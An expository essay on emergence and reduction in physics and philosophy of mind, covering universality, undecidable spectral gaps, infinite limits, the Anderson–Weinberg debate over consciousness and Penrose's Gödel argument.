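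Physicists and philosophers who lean towards the view that the derivation is impossible in principle cite the amount of computation it would take, the way the behaviour of large systems doesn't depend on the details of their parts, proofs that some properties of matter are uncomputable, and the infinite limits that physicists use to describe phase transitions.

### The cost of calculation

Take $n$ particles that each have two states, such as up and down. In classical physics, a complete description answers one yes-or-no question per particle, so 100 particles need 100 bits. In quantum mechanics, the particles can be in a combination of all their possible arrangements at once, and a complete description gives a number, called an *amplitude*, for every arrangement. Two particles have four arrangements, three have eight, and $n$ have $2^n$. For 100 particles the number of amplitudes is

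$$2^{100} = 1{,}267{,}650{,}600{,}228{,}229{,}401{,}496{,}703{,}205{,}376 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30},$$

which is about 180 times the number of atoms in a human body. Every extra particle doubles it. With 270 particles, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe.

In their January 2000 essay *The Theory of Everything*, Robert Laughlin and David Pines draw a drastic conclusion from this growth. Laughlin had shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics for explaining a strange state of electrons in magnetic fields, and Pines was a theorist of solids and superconductors. They begin with the quantum equation for electrons and atomic nuclei, which needs only a few measured quantities, such as the charge and mass of the electron. They say this equation is already a theory of everything for everyday purposes.

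But the Schrödinger equation becomes very hard to solve as the number of particles grows. If describing one particle takes $N$ numbers, describing $k$ particles takes $N^k$. A coarse grid with ten points in each direction needs 1,000 numbers for one particle and $10^{30}$ for ten. Laughlin and Pines conclude that no computer will ever solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and that predicting the behaviour of a human brain from it is "patently absurd". They grant that approximate calculations explain the sizes of atoms, the strengths of chemical bonds and why some materials are transparent. But theorists adjust these approximations to fit experiments, so the methods are least reliable where experiments are scarce.

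The limit of ten particles is too strict as a general rule. Writing down an arbitrary state takes $2^n$ amplitudes, but the states that occur in nature are often far from arbitrary. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) point out in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that, for chains of particles with a gap between the lowest energy and the next, a short description approximates the lowest-energy state well and efficient algorithms can compute its properties. A quantum computer also avoids the storage problem, because it can represent $n$ two-state particles with $n$ of its own, though not every question about them becomes easy to answer.

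An ideal reasoner has unlimited memory by definition, so the amount of calculation required limits only real people and computers, though it limits them severely. McKenzie lists the few new states of matter that theorists predicted before anyone observed them, such as topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their surfaces. In every case the theorists started from a simplified model that left out most of the detail, rather than from the full equation for the electrons and nuclei of a particular material.

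### Protectorates and exact results

Laughlin and Pines also argue that some large-scale facts have no deductive link to the microscopic equation. Their best examples are quantities with exact values. The magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in whole multiples of $h/2e$, which they call the Josephson quantum, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $e$ is the charge of the electron. In the *quantum Hall effect*, a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field conducts electricity sideways, and the conductance takes values fixed by $e^2/h$. Both effects are so precise that physicists use them to measure constants of nature, although no two samples have their atoms in the same places.

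Laughlin and Pines argue that only approximate calculations are possible for so many particles, and that an approximate calculation cannot predict an exact result. They conclude that the exactness comes from "higher organizing principles". These are broken symmetry in the superconductor and *localization* (the trapping of electrons by irregularities in the material) in the Hall effect. They add that the effects would stay exact even if the microscopic theory were different.

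Laughlin and Pines call a state of matter a *quantum protectorate* if an organising principle alone determines how it behaves at low energies. The simplest case is an ordinary insulating crystal, whose lowest-energy disturbances are sound waves whatever atoms it is made of. Studying those waves therefore reveals little about the atoms. Laughlin (2000) says in *Mesoscopic Protection*, an abstract for a lecture he gave that June, that it is a mistake to think such precise effects follow deductively from the microscopic laws.

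But a deduction does not have to compute every amplitude. The electron pairs in a superconductor share a common phase, and if you follow that phase once around a ring, it must return to its starting value. It must therefore have gone through a whole number $n$ of cycles. In quantum mechanics, a magnetic flux $\Phi$ shifts the phase of a particle with charge $q$ by $q\Phi/h$ cycles. Each pair has charge $2e$, so

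$$\frac{2e\,\Phi}{h} = n, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Phi = n\,\frac{h}{2e}.$$

The result is exact because the number of cycles must be whole, whatever the arrangement of the atoms. The deduction assumes that the electrons have paired up and locked their phases together, which physicists needed experiments and approximations to learn. Given that premise, the exactness follows from quantum mechanics. So one can derive from the microscopic theory that the details don't matter, and their irrelevance does not show that the link is missing.

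Laughlin and Pines are more persuasive when they say that someone with the equation but no experiments could not work out the organising principles. This is Anderson's point about what people can do, and the history of superconductivity supports it.

### Why details drop out

Physicists have a general method for finding out which details matter, called the *renormalisation group*, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s. They repeatedly *coarse-grain* a system, which means replacing a detailed description with a less detailed one, as when you zoom out from a photograph until neighbouring dots merge.

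The standard example is the *Ising model*, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbouring magnets tend to line up, but heat disrupts their alignment. Let $K$ be the strength of the tendency to line up divided by the temperature. When $K$ is large, most of the magnets point the same way and the grid is magnetised. When $K$ is small, they point up and down at random and the grid has no overall magnetism.

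Take three magnets in a row and remove the middle one. Each pair of neighbours contributes a factor of $e^{K}$ to the probability if they agree and $e^{-K}$ if they disagree. If the outer two magnets agree with each other, the middle one can agree with both or with neither, and adding the two possibilities gives $e^{2K} + e^{-2K}$. If the outer two disagree, the middle one always agrees with one and disagrees with the other, which gives $1 + 1 = 2$. The outer magnets therefore behave exactly as if they were direct neighbours with a new strength $K'$, where

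$$e^{2K'} = \frac{e^{2K} + e^{-2K}}{2} = \cosh 2K .$$

On a two-dimensional grid, removing magnets creates more complicated connections among those that remain. A simple approximation, due to Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff, doubles the strengths first and then removes magnets as before, which gives

$$K' = \tfrac12 \ln \cosh 4K .$$

The new grid has twice the spacing and follows the same kind of rule, so one can apply the formula again and again:

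| Starting $K$ | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.283 | falls to zero: no magnetism |
| 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.330 | grows without limit: magnetism |

The two starting values are almost the same but lead to opposite results. Between them, at about 0.305, $K'$ equals $K$ and the grid looks the same at every scale. This is the *critical point*, where magnetism first appears as the grid cools.

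Near the critical point, each step multiplies the difference between $K$ and its critical value by about 1.68. Each step also halves the size of the patches of aligned magnets, measured in grid spacings. Together these facts determine how the patch size $\xi$ grows as $K$ approaches the critical value $K^*$:

$$\xi \propto |K - K^*|^{-\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.68} \approx 1.34 .$$

The approximation is crude, since an exact solution gives a critical value of 0.441 and $\nu = 1$. But it shows that numbers like $\nu$, called *critical exponents*, depend on how the coarse-graining rule behaves near the critical point, not on the grid's starting strength. Systems with different microscopic details have the same exponents if coarse-graining takes them to the same critical point.

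This is *universality*, and it holds for real substances. Above 374 °C there is no difference between liquid water and steam. Just below that temperature, at the right pressure, the two have slightly different densities, and the difference grows as $(T_c - T)^{\beta}$, where $T_c$ is the critical temperature. The magnetisation of a *uniaxial* magnet, whose atoms line up along a single axis, follows the same law with the same $\beta$, about 0.326. Halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces both the density difference and the magnetisation to about 80% of what they were.

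*Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) emphasises that water and such magnets are made of different atoms that obey different force laws. But a small region of the fluid is denser or less dense than average, just as a small region of the magnet points mostly up or mostly down. Coarse-graining preserves this resemblance and the number of dimensions but removes nearly everything else.

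*Is higher-order physics different?* (2026) argues that universality makes "more is different" a scientific statement rather than a slogan, because it explains why large-scale laws are simpler than microscopic ones and largely independent of them. Physicists derive this independence. Each row of the table follows from a rule about neighbouring magnets. *Two Shades of Quark Color* (2025) says that Wilson's method permits derivation from one scale to another while leaving the large-scale laws autonomous.

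Universality also makes it harder to test a theory of the parts using large-scale experiments. McKenzie notes that a theory can agree with such experiments even if its account of the parts is wrong. For example, classical and quantum treatments of an ordinary gas predict the same relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, a theory of the mind might predict behaviour well while being wrong about how neurons work.

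### Multiple realisability

Philosophers had their own version of this idea before they took an interest in critical exponents. In 1974, Jerry Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" that the laws of economics and psychology do not reduce to those of physics, although every economic or mental event is a physical event. People can pay with strings of shells, with banknotes or by signing a cheque, and these have nothing interesting in common physically. A law about payments therefore has no single counterpart in physics. Fodor thought the same was probably true of mental states. If an octopus and a person can both be in pain, then pain is *multiply realisable*, meaning that different physical arrangements can produce it. (Kim later used the same premise to argue against the autonomy of psychology.)

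In 2000, the philosopher Robert Batterman argued that universality is multiple realisability within physics. He distinguished between asking why a particular system behaves as it does and asking why so many different systems behave alike. Complete calculations for water and for a magnet would explain why each behaves as it does, but not why their critical exponents agree. The renormalisation group explains the agreement by showing that the differences between the two systems disappear under coarse-graining.

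An ideal reasoner could follow every atom in a person and in an octopus and correctly predict that both will pull away from something hot. To explain why they behave alike, the reasoner would still have to find the features they share and show that their other features make no difference. This need is the strongest reason to think a higher-level science is more than a convenience for people who cannot do the calculations.

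Physicists know which features water and magnets share, but nobody has yet found a way of coarse-graining nervous systems that gives the same description of a human brain and an octopus brain. We can only hope that a future theory will justify the comparison with pain. *From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) suggests a way to measure progress towards such a theory. It treats a higher-level description as more emergent if it survives a wider range of microscopic changes, and as reduced if someone can derive it from the lower level with known margins of error. Temperature would count as both highly emergent and reduced.

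### Uncomputable magnets

Some results seem to show that the stronger claim is true of certain kinds of matter. They rely on the *halting problem*, which is to work out whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a program could run the algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. A problem that no algorithm can solve in every case is called *undecidable*.

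Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, set out to prove a version of Anderson's claim by encoding a computer in an infinite Ising grid. The magnets in their grids interact with different strengths, in a pattern that repeats from block to block. They chose the interactions so that, in the grid's lowest-energy state, each layer of blocks represents the next step of a cellular automaton, a system of cells like the Game of Life. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting pattern. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation, so the lowest-energy state can contain the whole history of a program.

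They then added large blocks whose magnets all point one way if a particular cell is live and the other way if it is dead. The grid's magnetisation therefore depends on the average number of live cells over all time, which can depend on the outcome of the program. An algorithm that could compute the magnetisation of any such grid from its interactions could also answer undecidable questions about programs. Gu and colleagues conclude that even a theory of everything might not be enough to derive how matter behaves on a large scale.

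Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result about a property that physicists often study. The *spectral gap* is the difference between a system's lowest energy and the next lowest. A system is *gapped* if this difference stays above some fixed positive value however large the system gets, and *gapless* if the allowed energies above the lowest merge into a continuous range. Whether a material is gapped affects how it responds to small disturbances and whether it is near a phase transition. Anderson asked in 1973 whether certain two-dimensional magnets have a gap.

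Cubitt and colleagues constructed a family of two-dimensional quantum grids, numbered by $n$. Grid $n$ is gapped if a universal program halts on input $n$ and gapless if it never does. The lowest-energy state again contains a history of the computation, this time as a quantum combination of all its steps, and halting raises the energy. With a single copy of the computation, this increase would shrink to zero as the system grew. They therefore placed copies along the sides of squares in a tiling that never repeats exactly, with squares of sizes 4, 16, 64 and so on. If the program halts, the number of squares large enough for it to finish grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total increase in energy. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) explains that the same technique makes essentially any property of the lowest-energy state undecidable.

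Both proofs need infinite systems. A computer with limited memory has only finitely many configurations, so if it runs long enough it must either halt or repeat a configuration and then loop forever. An observer who records the configurations can tell which. Similarly, someone with enough time could list every arrangement of a finite Ising grid and pick the one with the lowest energy. One can also calculate the energies of a finite quantum grid to any accuracy from a finite table of numbers. A ten-by-ten grid of two-state particles already requires a table with $2^{100}$ rows, but that makes the calculation impossible only in practice, not in principle.

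Gu and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They accept that most scientists think finite systems are computable, but also cite *The Emperor's New Mind* by the physicist Roger Penrose, who disagrees. They reply that physicists cannot understand real materials without concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. This is a good defence of the concepts, but it does not show that any real magnet has a magnetisation that an ideal reasoner could not calculate.

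The spectral gap result matters for finite grids because some grids look gapless at every size up to an enormous threshold and then suddenly develop a large gap. No algorithm can compute this threshold in general, so nobody can safely assume that a large sample will behave like the small ones that computers can simulate. But an ideal reasoner would not need to extrapolate, because it could directly calculate the energies of a grid of any given size.

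It is unclear whether matter like this could exist. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, and each particle in them needs an enormous number of possible states. In 2020, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two other researchers proved that the gap can also be undecidable for one-dimensional chains. But Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed in July 2026 that the one-dimensional result is very fragile, because its proof depends on an exact cancellation between two energies. An arbitrarily small extra energy at certain sites disturbs the cancellation and makes the problem decidable. They do not know whether the two-dimensional result is equally fragile, but they suspect that no such simple change would upset it, because the tiling in its proof is very rigid.

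Even so, the interactions in these infinite grids fix whether each grid has a gap, because every program either halts or runs for ever, yet no single finite procedure can derive the answer from the interactions in every case. Physics could therefore fix consciousness, without contradiction, even if nobody could derive it. But we still lack a reason to think that this is true of a brain, which has a finite number of atoms, about $10^{26}$.

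### The infinite limit

Gu and colleagues' defence of infinite systems raises a more general puzzle. Physicists calculate a material's thermal properties, such as its heat capacity, from the logarithm of a sum with one term, $e^{-E/kT}$, for each possible state, where $E$ is the energy of the state. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, so a finite sum of them is smooth too, and so is its logarithm. A finite system therefore cannot have a perfectly sharp phase transition, with a sudden jump or kink. Yet the water in a kettle boils, even though it has a finite number of molecules.

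Physicists get a sharp transition by letting the number of particles $N$ go to infinity. This limit is *singular*, meaning that something true at the limit is false for every finite $N$. Batterman argued in 2002 that explanations of universality depend essentially on limits like this. As *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* summarises his view, no description of a finite system could replace them. If he is right, phase transitions may not reduce to the behaviour of molecules.

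Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts, or of smaller versions of the system, and reduction as deduction, much as Ernest Nagel did. Although the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not in its premises, he argues that novel behaviour can be deduced by first taking the limit in which a parameter $N$, such as the number of parts, goes to infinity. He also argues that a weaker form of the behaviour already appears when $N$ is finite, and that only this weaker form is physically real.

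One of his examples is a roulette wheel that Henri Poincaré discussed. Suppose the wheel has $N$ red slots alternating with $N$ black ones. Let $x$ be the place where the ball stops, as a fraction of the way around the wheel, and suppose that the croupier's habits make larger values of $x$ more likely, with a probability density of $2x$. If there is one red slot followed by one black slot, the chance of black is 75%. In general it is

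$$P(\text{black}) = \frac12 + \frac{1}{4N},$$

which is 51.4% for 18 slots of each colour and 50.025% for 1,000. In the limit it is exactly 50%, and the same is true for any other smooth pattern of spinning. The even odds are novel, because the croupier's spin is nothing like even, and they are robust, because they do not depend on the croupier. One can deduce them by taking the limit, and any wheel with many slots already has them approximately. Nobody needs to believe in a wheel with infinitely many slots, whose slots would have no width at all.

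This limit is not singular, because the odds approach 50% smoothly. Butterfield uses it partly to show that emergence does not require a singular limit. Phase transitions do involve one, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to them. In a magnet, the transition becomes blurred when the patches of aligned atoms are as large as the magnet itself. In three dimensions $\nu$ is about 0.63, so for a cube 30 million atoms wide, or roughly a centimetre, the blurring covers a fraction of the critical temperature of about

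$$(3 \times 10^7)^{-1/0.63} \approx 10^{-12} .$$

The laws for finite systems predict the very steep change that people observe. A thermometer would have to be accurate to about a trillionth of the temperature to distinguish this change from a perfectly sharp transition. The infinite limit is a simple and extremely accurate description of it.

Butterfield thinks part of the dispute is about what the lower-level theory includes. Sharp transitions can be derived from a theory that includes the infinite limit, but not from one restricted to finite systems. He also warns against expecting much from supervenience. A magnet's large-scale properties supervene on its atoms, meaning that they cannot change unless something about the atoms does, but this doesn't tell us what the many arrangements that produce the same magnetisation have in common. In a companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*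 (2011), he argues that emergence can occur without supervenience, and supervenience without emergence.

McKenzie accepts Butterfield's examples as rigorous and concludes that a novel property can still be reducible. However, *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) argues that the bridge principles needed for reduction belong to neither the higher theory nor the lower one, so the standard two-theory picture doesn't explain where they come from. This is a fair objection to the general model of reduction, but it matters less when the bridge principle is a definition, as with magnetisation, which is the average direction of the atomic magnets.

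More recent work also weakens Anderson's argument that a shape, such as that of a football-shaped nucleus, has a rigorous definition only when there are infinitely many particles. *Artificial versus Natural Atoms* (Yannouleas, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on tiny devices that trap a few electrons or atoms. When the energy of the electrons' mutual repulsion is much smaller than their quantum energy of motion, they spread out like waves. When it is much larger, they stay apart and form a crystal-like pattern called a *Wigner molecule*.

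The stationary states of an isolated, symmetrical device keep its full symmetry, as those of ammonia do. The electrons still form a pattern, which appears in their positions relative to one another and in energy levels like those of a rotating, vibrating molecule. A small outside disturbance can pin the pattern in one orientation. Theorists obtain all of this from Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for a handful of particles and without taking the number of particles to infinity. Yannouleas classes it as weak emergence. Theorists still needed the idea of a molecule to make sense of the results, so Anderson was right that the concept is indispensable, but it does not require an infinite system.

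### What this gives a science of mind

Apart from the element of chance in quantum mechanics, nobody has yet found a physical property of a finite physical system that its microscopic laws and state do not determine, or that a reasoner with unlimited time and memory could not derive from them. But Anderson's view has survived scrutiny. He held that each level needs its own concepts and explanations, and that people usually have to discover these by studying that level.

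If the mind is like this, psychologists do not have to wait for physics. They could discover laws of memory or attention that hold for brains with very different wiring, and a list of the positions of all the atoms in one brain would not replace those laws. Lower-level theories could still help, since coarse-graining can explain why a law holds and when it will fail.

Temperature and magnetism also have this kind of autonomy, and an ideal reasoner could derive both from atoms, so the autonomy of the mind does not support the idea that experience is strongly emergent. But it does not show that anyone could derive experience, either. The derivation of a magnet's behaviour starts from a definition of magnetisation in terms of atoms, and it is an open question whether experience has a definition of that kind.

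## What did Anderson and Weinberg each say about the mind?

Steven Weinberg (1933–2021) helped build the *standard model*, the quantum theory of the known particles and of every force between them except gravity. He was Anderson's best-known opponent and also wrote about how far physics could explain the mind. Anderson wrote "More Is Different" against Weisskopf, though *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) and some other works treat it as a reply to Weinberg. Anderson's quarrel with Weinberg grew in the 1980s, when particle physicists wanted the US government to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator of unprecedented size and cost.

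Weinberg defended the collider in 1987 on the basis of what he called "objective reductionism". *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* explains that he meant scientific explanations converge on particle physics, and that this is a fact about nature rather than about how scientists organise their research. On 4 August 1993, he and Anderson testified one after the other at a congressional hearing. According to Zangwill's *Philip Anderson* (2022), Weinberg argued that the collider would address the most fundamental questions, and Anderson replied that other fields had equally important questions and might lose their funding. Congress cancelled the collider two months later, mainly because of rising costs, poor management and politics. The two men kept arguing in essays and book reviews, where they also discussed the mind.

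### What Weinberg meant by reductionism

Weinberg set out his position in "Reductionism Redux", an essay that The New York Review of Books published in October 1995. He was responding to a symposium at Jesus College, Cambridge, where several speakers had attacked reductionism, and he complained that critics conflated different ideas.

*Petty reductionism* is the view that things behave as they do because of the properties of their parts. A diamond, for example, is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Weinberg thought this view was often right but not worth defending fiercely. Einstein explained Newton's theory of gravity with a new principle about space and time, without referring to what objects are made of. And in particle physics, the idea of a "part" breaks down. Loosely speaking, a proton contains three quarks, but each quark is surrounded by a cloud of other particles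 that occasionally combine into protons, so one could say that the quark is briefly made of protons.

Weinberg defended *grand reductionism*, the view that all of nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, apart from initial conditions and historical accidents. The laws of physics do not require that the Earth exist or that our ancestors survive, so even if Weinberg was right, nobody could derive the existence of human beings from the laws alone. An ideal reasoner would also need to know how the universe began and how every chance event turned out.

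Weinberg also distinguished reductionism as a programme for research from reductionism as a view of nature. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's weather should probably think about cold fronts, not molecules. But cold fronts behave as they do because of the properties of air and water vapour, which depend on chemistry and physics. No laws of weather are logically independent of physics.

Weinberg pictured every principle of science as a dot on a huge chart, with arrows running into each dot from the principles that explain it. If you follow the arrows backwards, they seem to lead to a common source, the final laws of nature. The principles near the source are not more useful than the others, but in theory the others could be derived from them mathematically.

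This is a claim about what follows from the laws, whereas Anderson's attack on the constructionist hypothesis was mostly about what people can work out. There was little dispute on the latter point, as the Cambridge physicist Brian Pippard, whom Anderson had criticised in 1972, recognised. In *Still seduced by the final theory*, Pippard (2002) observed that Weinberg and his critics agreed that nobody could derive the rules that govern complex systems from the fundamental laws alone.

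### George comes home from prison

One of the speakers at Jesus College, the moral philosopher Mary Midgley, asked how the language of physics could convey the meaning of a sentence such as "George was allowed home from prison at last on Sunday", and what the physics of "home", "allowed" or "at last" would be.

Weinberg replied that he knew of no physicist trying to use physics for this. People and prisons are too complicated for anyone to predict by following their particles, and a printout of every particle's motion would not interest us anyway. We want to know whether George is happy to be out, which is different from being interested in his nerve cells. Weinberg accepted that mind emerges from the biology of complicated animals, as life emerges from the chemistry of complicated molecules. But he held that the rules governing minds follow from deeper principles. George's nervous system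 evolved as it did because of physics, chemistry and historical accidents.

Weinberg concluded that psychology has no free-standing principles, meaning principles that need no explanation from a deeper level. He noted that the University of Texas library had eighteen books called *Principles of Psychology*, but argued that scientists must ultimately understand those principles by studying the brain, and the brain through physics and chemistry. He thought reductionism was useful mainly because it ruled out alternatives, such as a life force or a soul with its own laws.

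The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had called it "silly reductionism" to reduce a theory of someone's behaviour to a theory of molecular interactions. He argued that the brain does not run a fixed program, because a kind of natural selection among groups of nerve cells shapes it throughout life. Weinberg saw no great difference between natural selection that ends before birth and natural selection that continues for a few decades afterwards. He asked whether Edelman's point differed, except in degree, from what a botanist could say about a rose.

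That is a good reply about memory or behaviour, but Weinberg thought consciousness was a different kind of problem. He wrote that it "poses the greatest challenge to reductionism", because we know about it directly and not through the senses, so it is hard to see how the ordinary methods of science could apply to it. He criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner for refusing to deal with consciousness, and thought the chemist Peter Atkins, whose polemic for reductionism he had enjoyed, was not sensitive enough to the difficulty.

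Weinberg did not see how "anyone but George will ever know how it feels to be George". But he could readily believe that scientists would one day explain all of George's behaviour reductively, at least in principle, including what George says about his feelings. He expected consciousness to be one of the emergent higher-level concepts in that explanation.

### Do the two statements fit together?

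The two statements do not contradict each other. Whether they are compatible with grand reductionism depends on what other people can never know about George.

Perhaps Weinberg meant only that nobody else can be in George's state. A vet can understand everything about how a horse digests hay without being able to digest hay, and a scientist could likewise have a complete explanation of George's relief without feeling relieved. On this reading the explanation omits no facts, and grand reductionism can still be true, because it does not imply that understanding a state puts anyone into it.

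But perhaps there is a fact about what George's relief is like that other people could not learn even from a complete account of his brain. This fact could not be a mathematical consequence of the laws of physics and the state of his brain, because anyone good enough at mathematics could learn such a consequence. There might still be a general rule that anyone whose brain is in George's state has this feeling, but the rule would be a principle of psychology that does not follow from anything deeper, and Weinberg said there were no such principles.

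Weinberg did not say whether he meant what Chalmers calls the easy problems of consciousness or the hard problem. His remark that we know consciousness directly suggests that he saw a real gap, but he expected the concept of consciousness to appear in an explanation of behaviour, much as the concept of a cold front appears in an explanation of rain. A concept used this way describes what consciousness does, so it would help with the easy problems, but Weinberg gave no argument that it would help with the hard problem.

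Weinberg had a general argument for expecting reduction to succeed. Physicists and biologists have followed the arrows of explanation from heat, chemistry and heredity back towards physics. This record is strong evidence against a life force, which people once thought life needed. It is weaker evidence about experience, because in all these cases scientists were explaining something they could observe from outside.

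Pippard made a similar objection. He said that science deals only with observations that all observers can agree on. He and his friends can agree that somebody laughed at a joke or blushed, but nobody else can observe the private thought behind the laugh. Scientists do use symbols for things they cannot observe, such as an electric field, but they replace these with something measurable in the final result. So a scientist who studied a robot could conclude at most that it behaves "as if it thinks". Pippard took Weinberg to believe that fully understanding the "as if" might eventually bring thought itself into science, and he disagreed.

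Pippard's rule may be too strict. Scientists accept that the Earth has a core, which nobody has seen, because the core explains how earthquake waves travel. Similarly, George's relief might be the best explanation of his smile. But this only gives us reason to believe that the relief exists, and does not derive it from physics. We know what relief is like from our own lives, and we assume that George's is similar. A reasoner who had never felt anything could not make this assumption.

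### Anderson's reply: a web and not a tree

Weinberg included the essay's themes in his 2001 collection *Facing Up: Science and Its Cultural Adversaries*. In a review also titled *Facing Up*, Anderson (2002) joked that he seemed to be one of the "cultural adversaries". He agreed with 99% of Weinberg's opinions but said the remaining 1% was central to the book.

Anderson found Weinberg's arrows comforting because they give us confidence in our explanations, but he thought the structure of science was "more web than tree". Broad generalisations such as irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution connect the sciences, and they do not necessarily involve the details of the underlying fields. He therefore rejected Weinberg's statement, in another of the essays, that biology and economics have no freestanding principles.

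Irreversibility is the tendency of many processes to run in only one direction. Suppose a partition keeps 100 gas molecules in the left half of a box, and somebody removes it. Each molecule can now be on the left or the right, so there are $2^{100}$ arrangements, and only one has every molecule on the left. The gas spreads out and practically never returns. The count is the same for helium and nitrogen, and would be the same for particles unknown to the standard model.

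Adaptive evolution is just as general. It requires things that make copies of themselves, with inherited differences that affect how many copies they make. Suppose that one individual in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 1% more offspring than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at $1/999$ and grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation, so the variant reaches half the population after $n$ generations, where

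$$1.01^{\,n} = 999, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.01} \approx 694 .$$

This calculation does not depend on DNA, let alone on quarks, so the same result would hold for organisms with a different chemistry or for self-copying computer programs.

Yet Weinberg also used evolution as an example, and he thought it was one of the great successes of reductionism. Darwin and Wallace explained adaptation by heredity and natural selection, later biologists explained heredity by genes, and Crick and Watson explained genes by the structure of DNA. With a large enough computer, one could explain DNA as a solution of Schrödinger's equation.

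Both men can be right about evolution, because they used "free-standing" in different senses. Weinberg meant that a principle needs no deeper explanation, while Anderson meant only that it does not depend on the details of the deeper level. Physics explains why organisms on Earth have heredity, and so why natural selection applies to them, but the calculation explains what happens to anything that has heredity, whatever its physics. Irreversibility is similar. A physicist can derive from mechanics that a particular gas will spread, given that its molecules began on the left, but a full account of helium would not show that every other gas does the same.

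Anderson's own work provided a good example of the web, because his idea about superconductors helped physicists to find the fundamental laws. During a sabbatical year in Cambridge, he learned from particle physicists that their theories gave no mass to the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Zangwill recounts how Anderson realised that his analysis of superconductors was relevant, because electric forces in a superconductor have an effect mathematically similar to giving a particle mass. He published the idea in 1963, and Peter Higgs developed a version compatible with relativity. The standard model, including the part for which Weinberg shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, relies on this mechanism.

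Weinberg could reply that this example concerns how physicists made a discovery. They learned how to think about the weak force by studying metals, but metals are not the reason its carriers have mass. His arrows show what explains what, regardless of the order in which people discover the explanations. The example is therefore strong evidence that condensed matter physics is not a mere application of particle physics, but it is not evidence against grand reductionism.

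### What they still disagreed about

Anderson and Weinberg agreed on much more than their famous dispute suggests. Both thought that people, like everything else, obey the laws of physics, and neither thought that anyone could predict a person from those laws in practice. In his 2012 interview with Matthews, Anderson said that Weinberg had defended reductionism much more subtly and eloquently than Stephen Hawking or David Gross.

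They also agreed that psychology needs support from lower-level sciences. In *Will science fix it for 'us'?*, a review of essays about the next fifty years of science, Anderson (2003) praised the psychologist Paul Bloom for proposing that explanations of psychological phenomena must rest on neurology and evolution. In the *Facing Up* review, Anderson described his view as closer to that of the biologist E. O. Wilson, who used the word *consilience* for the joining of different branches of knowledge into one. Anderson thought that the links between the sciences at every level, not only through the equations of physics, were a strong defence against people who claimed that science was a collection of separate fantasies.

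According to *Appearing Out of Nowhere*, many philosophers have concluded that Anderson simply confused *epistemological* emergence, which concerns what people can know or derive, with *ontological* emergence, which concerns what exists. This verdict is too harsh. Anderson accepted in 1972 that everything obeys the same laws, and a general principle like natural selection gives scientists something that a derivation for one species does not. But it is fair to say that his evidence supports only a kind of emergence that Weinberg could accept. Butterfield complains that the Anderson–Weinberg debate often assumed that emergence and reduction are incompatible, whereas on his definitions they are compatible.

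Two disagreements remain. The first is whether a principle that would hold under many different fundamental laws is still explained by the actual ones. The second is about the value of research. Weinberg thought the search for the final laws had a special worth, which governments should consider when deciding what to fund. Anderson thought other sciences contained questions just as fundamental.

Neither disagreement settles whether an ideal reasoner could derive George's feelings. Anderson's web could include principles of psychology that hold for many kinds of brains, or even a principle that anything organised in a certain way is conscious. But nobody has shown that experience follows from any kind of organisation, in the way we can show by arithmetic that natural selection follows from heredity and unequal reproduction.

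### Penrose's new physics

Weinberg and Anderson were on the same side when the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that known physics cannot account for consciousness. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose began with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so no computer program could capture human understanding. He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he thought a future theory of quantum gravity would describe them.

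Penrose proposed that gravity ends a *superposition*, a quantum combination of several states, without anyone making a measurement, and does so sooner when more mass is in two places at once. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in *microtubules*, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) restate the theory, in which the brain "orchestrates" these events and each one results in a moment of awareness or choice.

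Chalmers (1995) also reviewed the book, in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, and pointed out that to see that $G(F)$ is true, you must first see that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ is a program as complicated as a human brain, there is no reason to think that its owner could see this. Penrose had a subtler argument, which assumes only that we know we are consistent, but Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. The contradiction comes from a statement $G$ that amounts to "I do not believe $G$". If you believed $G$, your beliefs would be inconsistent. You are certain that they are consistent, so you conclude that you do not believe $G$. But that is $G$, so now you do believe it. Any sufficiently reflective reasoner that was certain of its own consistency would have this problem, whether or not it was a computer.

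Chalmers also objected that quantum events in microtubules would explain experience no better than computation does. Penrose doubted that a computation could produce an inner life, since it seems that the computation could run "in the dark", without any experience. But the quantum events could seemingly happen in the dark too. This objection would stand even if Penrose were right about both Gödel and the microtubules.

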